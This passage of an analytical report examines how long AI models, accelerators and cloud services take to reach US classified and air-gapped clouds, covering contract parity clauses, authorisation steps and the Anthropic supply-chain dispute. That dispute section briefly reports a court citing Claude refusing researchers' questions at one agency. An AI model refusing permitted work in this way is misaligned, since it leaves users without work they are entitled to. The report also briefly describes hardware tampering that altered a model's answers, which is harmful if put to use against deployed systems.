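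Demand was probably the other part of the explanation. Intelligence agencies have large volumes of classified text and too few people to read it, and they asked for language models early. The CIA set up a ChatGPT-like service for unclassified work in 2023. Sheetal Patel, an assistant director of the agency, told a conference in April 2024 that countries were racing to bring generative AI to intelligence data and that the first to do it would win. AWS's Top Secret region was also three years older than its Secret one.

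Demand and separate approvals leave most of AWS's 313 days unexplained. A complete lack of chips does not explain them either, because AWS had announced H100 machines for the Secret region in August 2024, about 15 months before Bedrock arrived there. The region may have had too few H100s to run a shared service, the DISA review may have been slow, or AWS may have put its engineers on the Top Secret version first. The company has not given a reason. Bedrock's arrival date also covers only AWS's own service, and a contractor could have offered a model in the region earlier inside its own software.

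### GPT-5.2 and the months after it

GPT-5.2 has the shortest lag on record, at 35 days. Microsoft (2025) introduced it to commercial customers on 11 December 2025 through Foundry, the platform that now contains its OpenAI models. Microsoft's *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure for U.S. Government* (2026), dated 15 January 2026, reports that the model is available in both the Secret and Top Secret clouds. The lag was five days longer than the Pentagon's 30-day target for new models.

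Several conditions helped Microsoft bring GPT-5.2 to its classified clouds in 35 days. Azure OpenAI had been authorised at both the Secret and Top Secret levels for about a year, so Microsoft was adding a model to an approved service. It also had new hardware. Microsoft's *Azure Government* blog announced Nvidia H200 chips for both clouds on 4 December 2025, and AWS does not appear to have done the same for its own. Microsoft has not disclosed whether GPT-5.2 runs on the H200s, but it may, since large recent models need accelerators with a lot of memory and the timing fits. The company attributed an "accelerated release timeline" to requests from agencies, which suggests that 35 days was faster than its normal pace at the time.

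Between 15 January and 9 September 2026, Microsoft posted no further model notice for either classified cloud on that blog. In May, its defence page still presented GPT-5.2 as the frontier model for classified work. GPT-5.6 reached commercial Foundry on 9 July 2026, according to a reposted notice from Microsoft (2026). It reached Azure Government, the unclassified cloud, on 9 September, the date of Microsoft's *Advancing trusted AI innovation with Agents and new Azure OpenAI models* (2026), which does not mention the classified clouds.

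GPT-5.6 took 62 days to reach a government cloud that is connected to the internet, almost twice as long as GPT-5.2 took to reach two that are not. Isolated clouds therefore do not always wait longer for a model than connected ones. Newer models may also be running in the classified clouds without public notice.

AWS has moved faster in GovCloud. AWS (2026) reported the arrival of Claude Opus 4.8 there in the second half of June 2026. AWS (2026) then announced Claude Fable 5.1 for GovCloud on 1 September, the day Anthropic released it (9to5Mac, *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model, details here*, 2026). The model lag in GovCloud fell from 42 days to none in less than a year. There is no comparable public notice for AWS's Secret or Top Secret clouds, where the newest models with a public date are still Claude Gov Sonnet 4.5 and the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, respectively.

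### The Pentagon's agreements of May 2026

The Pentagon has tried to widen its choice of AI suppliers. On 1 May 2026 it announced agreements to bring AI into its classified networks, first with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, AWS and the start-up Reflection, and later the same day with Oracle. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* reported that the eight companies would work at IL6 and IL7, and described IL7 as a level for highly restricted data. IL7 is not one of the four levels in DISA's published guide. Officials said that using several suppliers would keep the department from depending on any one of them.

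The agreements gave no date on which any model would be available, so they can't be used to measure a lag. For Google and OpenAI they are mainly evidence of intent. Azure has hosted OpenAI's models in classified clouds since 2024, and the May agreement puts OpenAI on the Pentagon's list in its own name. Google's earliest dated deployment with the Pentagon was in December 2025, when Gemini became the first model on GenAI.mil, the department's AI portal for sensitive but unclassified data. Andrew Mapes, the acting deputy head of the Pentagon's AI office, told Federal News Network that the department intended to extend the portal to Levels 6 and 7 and expected more models within a few months.

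The next public additions were also unclassified. On 16 June, Konkel and Kelley (2026) reported in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* that OpenAI expected ChatGPT to join the platform in early July. It arrived on 31 August, about two months late, after what Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, described as months of security testing. Grok joined the same day, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. The delay shows that approval alone can take months, even for a well-known product with no air gap to cross.

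In October 2026, ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* summarised the department's progress, listing the May agreements and the two additions to GenAI.mil but no classified launch under the agreements. The military might prefer to keep such a launch quiet.

### A model excluded for legal and political reasons

Anthropic was missing from the May list, although Federal News Network described it as the first AI company to deploy its models on the Pentagon's classified systems. The cause was a policy dispute, not an engineering problem. In February 2026 Anthropic refused Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's demand to drop its limits on the use of Claude in autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, which relays Al Jazeera and Reuters. On 3 March Hegseth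 barred the company's products from the Pentagon's supply chain as a security risk. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), he relied on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) of 2018 and a section of Title 10, the part of the US Code that governs the armed forces.

Anthropic challenged both designations. On 27 August, a federal judge in California ruled against the Title 10 designation, which the judge considered unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the FASCSA designation by two votes to one. The Title 10 definition concerns the risk that an "adversary" might compromise a system, while FASCSA refers to "any person" (Mondaq, 2026,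 *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). The appeals court could therefore rule for the government without finding that Anthropic had hostile intentions. The dissenting judge read FASCSA as requiring the same malice as Title 10.

The court's reasoning matters especially for isolated systems. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government gave up its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The majority considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. It also considered that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, a problem Anthropic later fixed, and that the company had objected to a possible military operation under its terms of use.

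An air gap can keep a supplier from accessing a running model, but it cannot undo what the supplier trained into it. A customer that wants the newest model has to keep accepting new versions, and on the majority's reasoning, each version gives the supplier another opportunity to exert influence. Refusing new versions reduces this exposure but leaves the customer with an ageing model.

The case was still open in late November. On 13 October Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear it, and Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reported on 18 November that the government had opposed the request. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) considered a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The FASCSA designation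 remained in force in the meantime, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advised contractors after the September ruling.

Hegseth's order came 101 days after Claude Gov Sonnet 4.5 arrived in AWS's Secret region. The launch notice listed only two other models, the small Nova Lite and the Titan search model, so a Pentagon office that had to give up Claude would have lost the only frontier model on the list. AWS may have added others since. The Pentagon had set 30 September 2026 as its deadline for ending all work with Anthropic, but users had been slow to give up Claude, which many in government considered better than its competitors. According to Adevărul, Al Jazeera reported that the military had used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, which is a rare public hint of first real use.

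It is not public whether Claude still runs in AWS's classified regions. The order applies to Pentagon contracts, but the Top Secret cloud also serves agencies outside the department, so the same model in the same region could be open to one agency and closed to another. Claude Fable 5.1 went on sale in GovCloud while the designation was in force. Bedrock's IL6 authorisation covers the service and does not determine which models a given customer may use.

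### Whether the lag is shrinking

Some of these dates are for models and others are for the services that offer them. Microsoft opened Azure OpenAI to commercial customers in January 2023, so we can roughly estimate that service's lag and compare it with Bedrock's.

| What arrived | Isolated cloud | Commercial release | Classified date | What the classified date marks | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
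| GPT-4 | Azure Top Secret | 14 March 2023 | 2 May 2024 | Installation, before authorisation | 415 |
| GPT-4o | Azure Top Secret | 13 May 2024 | 16 January 2025 | Announced authorisation | 248 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | AWS Top Secret | 22 October 2024 | 13 January 2025 | Opening of Bedrock, with authorisation | 83 |
| Claude Gov Sonnet 4.5 | AWS Secret-East | 29 September 2025 (ordinary version) | 22 November 2025 | Opening of Bedrock | 54 |
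| GPT-5.2 | Azure Secret and Top Secret | 11 December 2025 | 15 January 2026 | Announced availability | 35 |
| Azure OpenAI (service) | Azure Top Secret | January 2023 | 16 January 2025 | Announced authorisation | about 730 |
| Bedrock (service) | AWS Top Secret | 28 September 2023 | 13 January 2025 | Opening, with authorisation | 473 |
| Bedrock (service) | AWS Secret-East | 28 September 2023 | 22 November 2025 | Opening | 786 |

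The lag for the five models fell steadily from 415 days to 35, but the service rows make it doubtful that the lag shrinks every year. Bedrock took 313 days longer to reach its second classified cloud than its first, when the wait should have been shorter if AWS had simply become faster at everything. Much of the fall in the model rows comes from the two Claude models, which AWS loaded on the day it opened Bedrock, itself 16 or 26 months late depending on the cloud.

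A better description is a slow first installation followed by updates that can be quick. GPT-5.2 is the clearest example of a quick update, because Microsoft already had an authorised service to put it on. GPT-4o may be another, but its 248-day lag includes the wait for the service's authorisation. One clear case is weak support for a general rule, especially as customers were pressing for speed.

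A short lag is also less valuable if updates are rare. Going by the notices alone, Microsoft's Top Secret customers got GPT-4o in January 2025 and nothing newer until GPT-5.2, 364 days later. On the day before GPT-5.2 arrived, the newest model with a public date in that cloud was 611 days old. The next day it was 35 days old, and by 9 September 2026 it was 272 days old, and GPT-5.6 had been commercially available for two months. If models arrive at regular intervals, the average age of the newest one is the lag plus half the interval. With a 35-day lag and one update a year, the average is about 217 days. Cutting the lag to zero would lower it to 182 days, while keeping the 35-day lag and updating every three months would lower it to about 80.

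## What contracts and directives require

American agencies have written clauses to limit lag into their largest cloud contracts since at least 2018. The clauses show how much delay the agencies would accept and where they expected it. The dated notices are better evidence of what providers then delivered.

### Deadlines in the Pentagon's JEDI plan

The strictest deadlines come from the Department of Defense's *Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) Cloud Statement of Objectives (SOO)* (22 August 2018). JEDI was to be a single cloud covering all of the Pentagon's classification levels. One of the SOO's eight objectives was commercial parity, meaning that government regions should keep pace with the provider's commercial offering. The Pentagon wanted its users to get new features soon after commercial customers did, at prices in line with commercial ones. Each new generation of hardware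 had to match the provider's public cloud "in all cases".

The provider would have had 30 days after a kickoff meeting to open its unclassified services, 180 days to deliver a Secret cloud and 270 days to cover all classified work, including Top Secret. These deadlines are for opening a cloud and have little to do with how current it stays. The deadlines relevant to lag are in a table of performance measures near the end of the document.

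| What the provider had to bring to the classified cloud | Deadline | Share that had to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware and networking on a par with the unclassified cloud | 30 days | 100 per cent |
| Operating systems, databases and hosted services on a par with the unclassified cloud | 24 hours | 99 per cent |
| New cloud services, and changes to existing ones | 30 days | 99 per cent |
| New products in the provider's public marketplace, with some exclusions | 30 days | 99 per cent |

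All four deadlines end when the product is ready for independent verification and validation, in which outsiders check that a system does what it should and nothing else. The Pentagon was therefore asking for something close to installation within 30 days. It set no deadline for the testing and authorisation that would follow, which depended on the government.

The starting points are less clear. The deadline for hardware and software would have been counted from "unclassified deployment", which could mean deployment in the provider's public cloud or in the unclassified part of JEDI. If it meant JEDI, a provider could have taken a year to bring a new chip to unclassified military users and still met the target by delivering it to classified users within another 30 days. The 24-hour and 30-day rules also overlap, because a change to a hosted service could fall under either.

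JEDI's deadlines were ambitious, even on the most generous reading. The H100 machine took 386 days to reach AWS's Secret region, almost 13 times as long as JEDI would have allowed. AWS was not working under JEDI, but the delay suggests that the Pentagon had set a goal well beyond ordinary practice. The Pentagon later replaced JEDI with another contract, and there seems to be no public record of how any provider performed against the four deadlines.

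### The intelligence agencies' narrower promise

The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) buys commercial cloud services for all the intelligence agencies. It set out its terms for a new contract in the *Commercial Cloud Enterprise (C2E) Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Statement of Work (SOW)* (revised draft, February 2020). The CIA asked for "technical parity", which was less demanding than the Pentagon's commercial parity. For services already in a classified cloud, the provider had to keep versions and security patches consistent with the commercial ones. It had to introduce new services and new generations of hardware only if they were "prioritized by the Government as having mission impact".

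Under these terms, some services may be missing from the Top Secret cloud because no agency asked for them. Counting missing services would then overstate how far the provider had fallen behind. The statement of work sets no deadline for new services, although the CIA left the detailed technical requirements to a separate document.

The CIA also explained how it would decide which products to review first. The Intelligence Community's criteria were mission need, the quality of the provider's documents, the quality of the implementation, user demand, and whether the provider had enough staff to evaluate, deploy and maintain the service. The CIA presumably expected more requests than it could handle at once, so a product could wait because it ranked low, even if it needed little work. That would fit the long delays for unglamorous machines such as the M6id, though the draft doesn't prove that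 any particular machine was delayed for this reason.

### What the current Pentagon contract demands

The Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC) is the Pentagon's main cloud contract, held by Google, Oracle, AWS and Microsoft since late 2022. Its parity clause is the broadest of the three. The Department of Defense's *Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability Performance Work Statement* defines commercial parity as a Pentagon catalogue that contains "every current and future Commercial Offering" at each classification level. Classified versions must also be functionally equivalent, so that people trained on the commercial product can use them, code written for one runs on the other, and the same commands produce the same behaviour, except where classification rules prevent this. Prices may not exceed commercial ones.

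Providers had to offer their Secret services within 60 days of the award and their Top Secret services within 180. Both periods are shorter than JEDI's, probably because AWS and Microsoft were already running clouds at both levels by 2022. As under JEDI, the provider had to deliver the services and all the paperwork an official needed to authorise them by the deadline, but the government decided when to authorise them.

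Full parity was due "as soon as possible", and at the latest 18 months after the award, or around the middle of 2024. AWS was already selling its M6id machines commercially before the contract began, but according to AWS they reached the Secret region in June 2025, about a year after the deadline. This does not show that AWS broke the contract, because a provider may request an exception from the contracting officer, the official who manages the contract for the government, and such requests are not public.

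The Pentagon's current contract requires the provider to submit each product launched after the award for authorisation within 30 days of its commercial release. The JEDI plan would have required the product to be in the classified cloud and ready for testing by then. The current requirement is weaker because submitting an application is easier than installing a product.

The parity clause does not cover marketplace products that an outside company owns, runs and provides itself. The Pentagon wrote this exemption before the boom in language models, and it is hard to apply to them. Anthropic owns Claude, but AWS runs it as part of Bedrock, so the exemption probably does not cover it there. If a developer ran its own model and sold access through a provider's marketplace, the clause would probably not require the provider to bring that model to a classified region.

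The Department of Defense also required each provider to offer the same specialised hardware across its data centres at a given classification level, so that customers could move work between them. Taken literally, this would mean that a provider offering H100s in one Secret data centre should offer them in its others. The clause sets no minimum number of chips, so it would do little to close the capacity gap.

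### How a service gets authorised

Authorisation under JWCC involves several decisions, and most of the time they take falls outside the provider's deadlines.

1. The provider prepares a security package, a set of documents showing how the service meets the government's requirements.
2. It sends the package to the right authority. A service that needs approval under FedRAMP, the civilian government's cloud security programme, goes there first and then to DISA. A service for the intelligence agencies goes to the security authority responsible for that cloud.
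3. Reviewers assess the service's technical safeguards and the way the provider manages and operates it.
4. An authorising official, a senior government officer who takes formal responsibility for the risk, decides whether to accept it. The Pentagon calls this general decision a provisional authorisation.
5. The provider adds the service to its Pentagon catalogue, and it must appear in the online marketplace within 24 hours of that change.
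6. The office that wants the service authorises its own system, which includes the service and whatever the office has built on top of it.

DISA decides for Secret and the intelligence agencies for Top Secret, but the division is not strict. The CIA's draft contract applies the agencies' own rule, Directive 503, to its Secret and Top Secret clouds, so a Secret region that serves soldiers and intelligence analysts may need both kinds of approval. Microsoft's Secret cloud has approvals of both kinds.

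Under JWCC, the provider has 30 days after the commercial release to apply to FedRAMP and another 30 days after FedRAMP's approval to apply to DISA. The parity clause sets no time limit on either review. In a hypothetical case where FedRAMP takes 180 days and DISA 120, a provider that applies on the last allowed day each time meets both deadlines, but its Secret customers wait 360 days after the commercial release for the provisional authorisation.

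The intelligence agencies' route requires one application instead of two. With the same 120-day review, a service submitted on day 30 would finish review on day 150. This difference may have helped Bedrock reach the Top Secret cloud ten months before the Secret one, but it can hardly be the only reason, since the CIA's ranking of requests could also delay a service.

### What reviewers examine

Under the CIA's draft, a provider must complete supply-chain questionnaires on the outside companies whose products it wants to use, down to the third level of subcontractors, before the government decides whether to accept the risk. This applies to hardware as well as software. For an AI server, the questionnaires would presumably cover the makers of the accelerators, memory and network equipment, and each new generation of chip could add companies to the list.

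The C2E terms require a Top Secret or Secret cloud to be housed in an accredited secure facility, which government staff may inspect without warning. Under JWCC, the Pentagon reserves a similar right to test the provider's systems by attacking them, using teams certified by the National Security Agency.

Most of this work supports many products at once. Officials do not have to accredit a building again when a customer wants a new database. This is probably why the first service in a region takes so long, while later additions can be quick. It also means that a 12-month delay for one product cannot simply be multiplied by the number of products waiting.

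### What a model update reopens

The parity clauses do not clearly settle whether a language model on an approved service counts as a new offering. JWCC requires providers to submit each new commercial offering, and a model with its own name and price in the catalogue looks like one. But the service that runs it is already authorised, and the provider must maintain that authorisation through continuous audits.

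The dates suggest that officials do not repeat the whole review for every model. GPT-5.2 lagged by 35 days, which left little time for a full review of Azure OpenAI at two levels. Reviewers more likely looked mainly at what had changed. If the existing software can run the new weights, the weights may need only a security scan and an evaluation of the model's behaviour.

An update could reopen more checks if the model needs new serving software, gains the ability to act on other systems or runs only on accelerators the region does not yet have. New accelerators would bring back the supply-chain checks and the wait for chips. A provider can therefore report a short lag for one model and a long one for the next even if the rules have not changed.

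### Reforms to the procedure

Recent reforms mostly aim to reduce the time reviewers spend on documents. Under JWCC, providers must be able to export their security information in the Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL), a standard format that software can read and check. In 2024 the government replaced the Joint Authorization Board, the FedRAMP panel named in the JWCC terms, with a new FedRAMP Board. In September 2025 the Pentagon announced its Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which is meant to replace periodic reviews of paperwork with automated and continuous checks.

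In the C2E draft, the CIA instead proposed to spread authorisation work across several agencies that would follow common standards, with one agency acting as the authorising official for each provider. This could shorten the queue if the agencies accepted one another's work, but it would increase the total effort if each agency repeated the checks.

It is unclear how much time the reforms save, because the government does not appear to publish how long classified reviews took before and after them. The reforms might have shortened the 259 days between GPT-4's installation in the Top Secret cloud and its announced authorisation, but not the 415 days before the installation.

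A private AI developer working in isolation could skip the government's procedure. But it might still want similar supply-chain checks, which take time, because a compromised network card could defeat the purpose of isolation.

### The 30-day target for models

The Pentagon set a much more specific goal on 9 January 2026. In a memo on AI strategy, Hegseth called for the department to have the latest models deployed within 30 days of their public release, and he made this a criterion for buying models in future. The parity clauses had covered a provider's whole catalogue, while this goal applied only to models, the products whose age mattered most to the department.

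The memo's 30-day target depends on what counts as "deployed". If installation is enough, Microsoft came close to meeting it with GPT-5.2. If the model must be authorised and in use, the 30 days must also cover the review and the customer's preparations.

GPT-5.2 is poor evidence that the memo worked. Thirty days from its release ended on 10 January, the day after the memo was dated, and Microsoft announced the model five days later. Nearly all the work must have been done before the memo set the target. GPT-5.6 later missed the 30-day target even in Microsoft's unclassified government cloud.

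The Pentagon could make the target binding in its next cloud contract. DISA published a draft for the large cloud providers on 20 May 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s JWCC follow-on would create cloud marketplace, expand AI and edge computing*. The draft calls for AI and machine-learning services at every classification level, including tools for training models. DefenseScoop reported that DISA expected to publish the final request for proposals by the end of the year and start awarding contracts in 2027. The current contract's last option period runs until 27 November 2027, so any stricter rule on models may be a year or more away.

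### Penalties and measurement

None of these parity clauses sets a fine or a price cut for a late product. A JWCC provider can have its contract terminated solely for losing control of its infrastructure, but one that misses the parity deadline faces only the general remedies in any federal contract. The Pentagon would be reluctant to use those remedies against a company that holds its classified data, especially over a missing server type.

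The CIA's draft allows the agency to drop a provider from the contract. The criteria include competitive pricing, technical innovation, security and continued success in the commercial market. Persistent lag is not listed as a separate criterion, but it could count against a company under technical innovation.

Competition may be a stronger incentive. JWCC has four providers, and an office that needs a new accelerator can order from whichever company has one. Under Hegseth's buying criterion, a slow supplier also risks losing future sales. This pressure is greatest for products customers ask for by name. It does little to speed up the release of an obscure storage service, and it weakens once an office has moved its data and software into one provider's cloud.

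The government collects information that could be used to measure lag. For JEDI, the Department of Defense planned to rely on providers' reports, independent audits or both. Under JWCC, the department receives a monthly report from each company, a timeline of planned products and a record of changes to the catalogue. The monthly report must give the number of physical processor cores, including GPUs, in use and available in each Availability Zone, and compare the department's share with the provider's total capacity. If the companies comply, the department has the figures needed to calculate the capacity gap, at least for JWCC. It has not made them public, and some would probably be classified.

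Some of the parity figures measure only how quickly services start up. The Department of Defense requires providers to start up a service in a classified region at least as fast as in a commercial one, and to report the times each month. A provider could score perfectly with half its catalogue missing from the classified region, because the measure covers only services already available there.

It is not publicly known whether officials have used the reports to judge compliance with the parity deadlines, so a clause is evidence only of what the buyer wanted when it signed. Providers may sign ambitious terms because they expect exceptions, and officials may grant exceptions because they would rather have a late product than none. The exceptions procedure in JWCC shows that the Pentagon foresaw this. If the Secret cloud had followed JWCC's 30-day rule, Bedrock would have arrived there in the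 autumn of 2023, about two years before it did.

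## How software, models and chips get into an isolated region, and what takes the time

Even with a perfect contract, engineers would have to move each product into the isolated region and make it run there. AWS and Microsoft publish little about how they do this for their classified regions. Google publishes more because it sells Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped, a packaged version of its cloud that runs in a customer's own building with no link to Google. Google has announced that the American government authorised this product for Secret and Top Secret intelligence work, and for Top Secret work at the Department of Defense. The product's manuals are therefore a fair guide to the steps, though a few racks in one building are much simpler to run than a region.

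### Moving a cloud service

Developers build the service on the low side and add a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Staff on the high side use the signature to check who made the software and whether anyone has altered it since.

Next, the developers gather all the files the service needs. Commercial software downloads much of what it needs during installation, including shared code libraries and operating-system updates, and those downloads would fail in a classified region. If the developers overlook one library, the installation stops until somebody sends it separately. A seller on AWS's marketplace offers an emulator of classified regions so that outside developers can find these faults before they send their software across.

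*Airgap Deployments Are Like Camping*, a blog post by Defense Unicorns, a company that packages software for the military, gives two ways to move software into an isolated region. Staff can copy the software bundle to a disc or portable drive and carry it in, or they can send it through a cross-domain solution, a controlled connection between networks at different classification levels. Microsoft (2023) described its cross-domain solution as an automated service, with filters that inspect the content and hardware that lets data travel only from Azure Government to Azure Government Secret. Such hardware typically uses an optical fibre with a transmitter at the less classified end and only a receiver at the more classified end, so no data can travel back.

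Some users waited years for an automated link. AWS's *Connecting Cloud-to-Cloud Infrastructure* (2020) described Diode, a service that controls the flow of data into the company's classified regions. At DISA, moving data from unclassified to classified networks still often meant burning CDs by hand, according to *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers* (Mohseni, 2025). In June 2025, the agency announced approval to use AWS's cross-domain service in Citadel, its shared set of tools for building and testing software. The link runs from Impact Level 5 to Impact Level 6 (ExecutiveGov, *DISA boosts DevSecOps support through software integration*). The four and a half years between the two dates may reflect a slow approval or a late request.

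After the transfer, staff check that the files arrived intact. Google tells its customers to compare checksums, which are short codes computed from a file's contents. Matching checksums show that the copy is identical to the original, but confirming who made the original requires a signature.

People inside the region then have to install the service without its developers. Microsoft's classified clouds have their own data centres, network fibre and staff of US citizens, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Top Secret Azure Cloud for Feds* (2021). An engineer who wrote the service on the unclassified side cannot log in to fix it. If it crashes, the error log stays on the classified network, because a one-way link carries nothing back. A cleared colleague has to read the log and describe the fault in unclassified terms, and the developers' correction then goes through the transfer process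 again. A fault that takes five attempts to fix would take a connected team five hours at one hour per attempt, but ten days if each attempt took two days to reach the region.

Staff inside the region also depend on the documentation that came with the software, so they are affected by faults that an engineer with internet access would hardly notice. Google fixed two such faults in version 1.16.2 of its air-gapped cloud. The product had shipped with outdated documentation, and pages hosted in its console returned an error.

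Testing may also take longer than in a commercial region. Erica Cooper, a guest on the Cables to Clouds podcast episode *The Secure Cloud That's Not For You*, said the government has little room for the kind of outage a company might tolerate. A provider that takes this seriously will run a new version elsewhere for a while before installing it in a classified region. In that case, some of the lag is deliberate and spares classified customers some of the bugs that commercial customers find first.

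Every patch has to go through the same process. On 8 March 2024 Google (2024) released version 1.9.11 of its air-gapped cloud with an operating-system image dated 12 February, and told customers to upgrade every machine with each release to get the security fixes. The image was therefore already 25 days old before any customer began to bring it inside. Even for the company's portable appliance, Google's *Update and patch device* instructs staff to fetch and install up-to-date tools and then move the files to a dedicated upgrade machine.

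The labour grows with the number of isolated sites. A provider with two Secret and two Top Secret regions has to install each patch four times, once in each region. DevOpsDays' *Automating Air-Gapped Network and Service Deployments in AWS*, the summary of an engineer's talk, describes teams that maintain systems by hand and document changes separately for each environment, until some of them burn out. The speaker was promoting automation and so had a reason to stress the problem.

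### Why a service has to wait for others

Cloud services depend on one another. A service that answers questions about a customer's documents may need other services to check the user's identity, hold encryption keys, store files and record activity, as well as a database to search. These are already running in a commercial region, but in an isolated region the service cannot work properly until the last of them is available.

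Suppose a service depends on twenty others, and each independently has a 95 per cent chance of already being in the region. The probability that all twenty are there is about 36 per cent (0.95^20). Having many dependencies also lengthens the wait. If each of the twenty arrives at a random time within the next 12 months, the average one arrives after 6 months, but the last arrives after about 11.4 months on average. A region can therefore have a nearly complete catalogue and still lack something that most new products need, especially the complicated ones.

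Developers can leave out a feature that the isolated region can't support, or write a substitute for it. When AWS opened Bedrock in its Top Secret cloud, it left out Knowledge Bases, the feature that searches a customer's documents. AWS gave no reason, but such a feature needs a database that can search by meaning, and the region may have lacked a suitable one. If developers write a substitute, someone has to maintain separate classified and commercial versions of the product.

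Some services also depend on a central control system in the provider's commercial network. For customers who run Azure in their own buildings, Microsoft sells "disconnected operations", an add-on that replaces the continuous cloud connection with a local appliance. A provider has to build such a substitute once, and later services can use it. This is partly why the first service takes a long time to reach an isolated region.

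### Moving a model

The weights of a language model are large but easy to move. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. That fits on a single portable drive, and a link running at one gigabit per second would transfer it in a little over two hours.

OpenAI used the portable method at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. According to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, a company representative arrived in May 2025 with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3. OpenAI had released the model in mid-April, so the weights arrived two to six weeks later.

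Classified use took longer. Los Alamos National Laboratory's supercomputer, Venado, moved to a secure network in August, according to Vox, and NNSA (2025), the agency that runs the weapons laboratories, announced on 28 August that OpenAI's models were running there. That was 134 days after o3's release, less than a third of the time GPT-4 took to reach Microsoft's Top Secret cloud. Los Alamos had a head start because it had announced the partnership and the plan to move Venado in January, before o3 was released.

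A model also needs serving software, which splits the weights across several accelerators and handles requests from many users at once. This software has to match the chips and their drivers, and a model with an unusual design may need a newer version than the region has. Safety filters are often smaller models that check requests and answers, so they need their own weights and accelerators. Microsoft brought in supporting components along with GPT-4, which helps explain why its first project took 18 months when copying the weights would have taken hours.

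Without outside connections, a model cannot search the web, and software that checks its licence with the maker's server may not start. Monitoring also suffers. Google warns users of air-gapped version 1.16.2 that the usage dashboards for Vertex AI, its machine-learning platform, show no data, because their queries look for Nvidia hardware and labels that may not exist in a given installation. The model's developer cannot see misuse either, because records of what users ask stay on the classified network, so the customer has to watch for abuse itself.

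The government and the AI company have to agree on which filters to install and who enforces the rules, which can delay a model that is technically ready. In February 2026 the Pentagon was pressing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI to offer models on classified networks without their usual restrictions, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks*. OpenAI had just accepted looser limits on the Pentagon's unclassified portal but said classified use would need a separate agreement.

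### Installing a rack of accelerators

Chips are the slowest of the three to move because, unlike software and models, they cannot be copied. When a new accelerator is scarce, its maker decides how many each cloud provider gets, and the provider decides which regions receive them. An agency using AWS cannot get round this by buying its own chips, because AWS does not let customers place hardware in its data centres.

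The supplier checks in the CIA's contract terms come next, and they should extend to firmware, the built-in software that controls each component. Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* relays a CNN report that Eclypsium, a security firm, changed a model's answers by tampering with the hardware it ran on. The attacker needs access to the server's network, and some protections have to be off. Nvidia replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios. An air gap makes a remote attack of this kind much harder, but it doesn't protect against firmware altered before delivery.

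The racks also need a suitable building. Officials accredited the buildings of Azure Government Top Secret under Intelligence Community Directive 705, according to Microsoft's *Azure Government Top Secret now generally available for US national security missions*. The directive covers the physical security of places that hold the most sensitive intelligence. A provider with spare room in an accredited building can add racks much sooner than one that has to build and accredit a new hall.

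Power and cooling may also limit which chips an isolated region can install. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts and can be cooled with air. Nvidia's newer racks of 72 GPUs draw roughly 120 kilowatts each and need liquid cooling. AWS opened its first classified regions in 2014 and 2017, before such racks were on sale, and it is not public how much of either region it has refitted. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that he had never expected to spend so much time thinking about power and water.

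Under Google's procedure, staff survey the site for space, power, cooling and connectivity, then design the installation and send a plan to a hardware supplier, which ships complete racks. After delivery, technicians connect the power and cooling, load matching versions of drivers and firmware, and run the machines under heavy load to find weak parts. In a connected data centre, the chip maker's engineers can monitor these tests remotely. At an isolated site, they have to come in person with the right clearance or wait for someone to describe the results.

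Repairs are harder throughout the machines' life. A part that may hold classified data must usually stay inside the facility until staff destroy it or erase it by an approved method. This mainly affects storage drives, because a GPU's working memory loses its contents without power. The site cannot simply return a failed drive under warranty, and the manufacturer cannot study why it failed.

Slow replacement also ties up money in spares. For example, if 5 per cent of 20,000 GPUs fail each year, a site loses about 19 a week. To keep every machine running, it needs about 38 spares if replacements take two weeks and about 154 if they take eight. A cluster that size can afford the extra GPUs. Delays in replacing an unusual network part or cooling pump may do more damage, because one such part can stop many GPUs.

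Microsoft and Los Alamos avoided much of the installation delay by converting machines they already had. Microsoft overhauled its supercomputer in Iowa, and Los Alamos ran Venado on open science for about a year before moving it to the classified network, as planned from the start. This approach lets engineers do the difficult early work with outside help and disconnect the machine once it is stable, but it also gives attackers time to tamper with the system before then. Conversion also takes the machine from its earlier users, and at Los Alamos the move cut off several research projects. Venado has 2,560 GPUs, about an eighth as many as the largest H100 cluster AWS advertised in 2023.

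### What officials complain about and how providers reply

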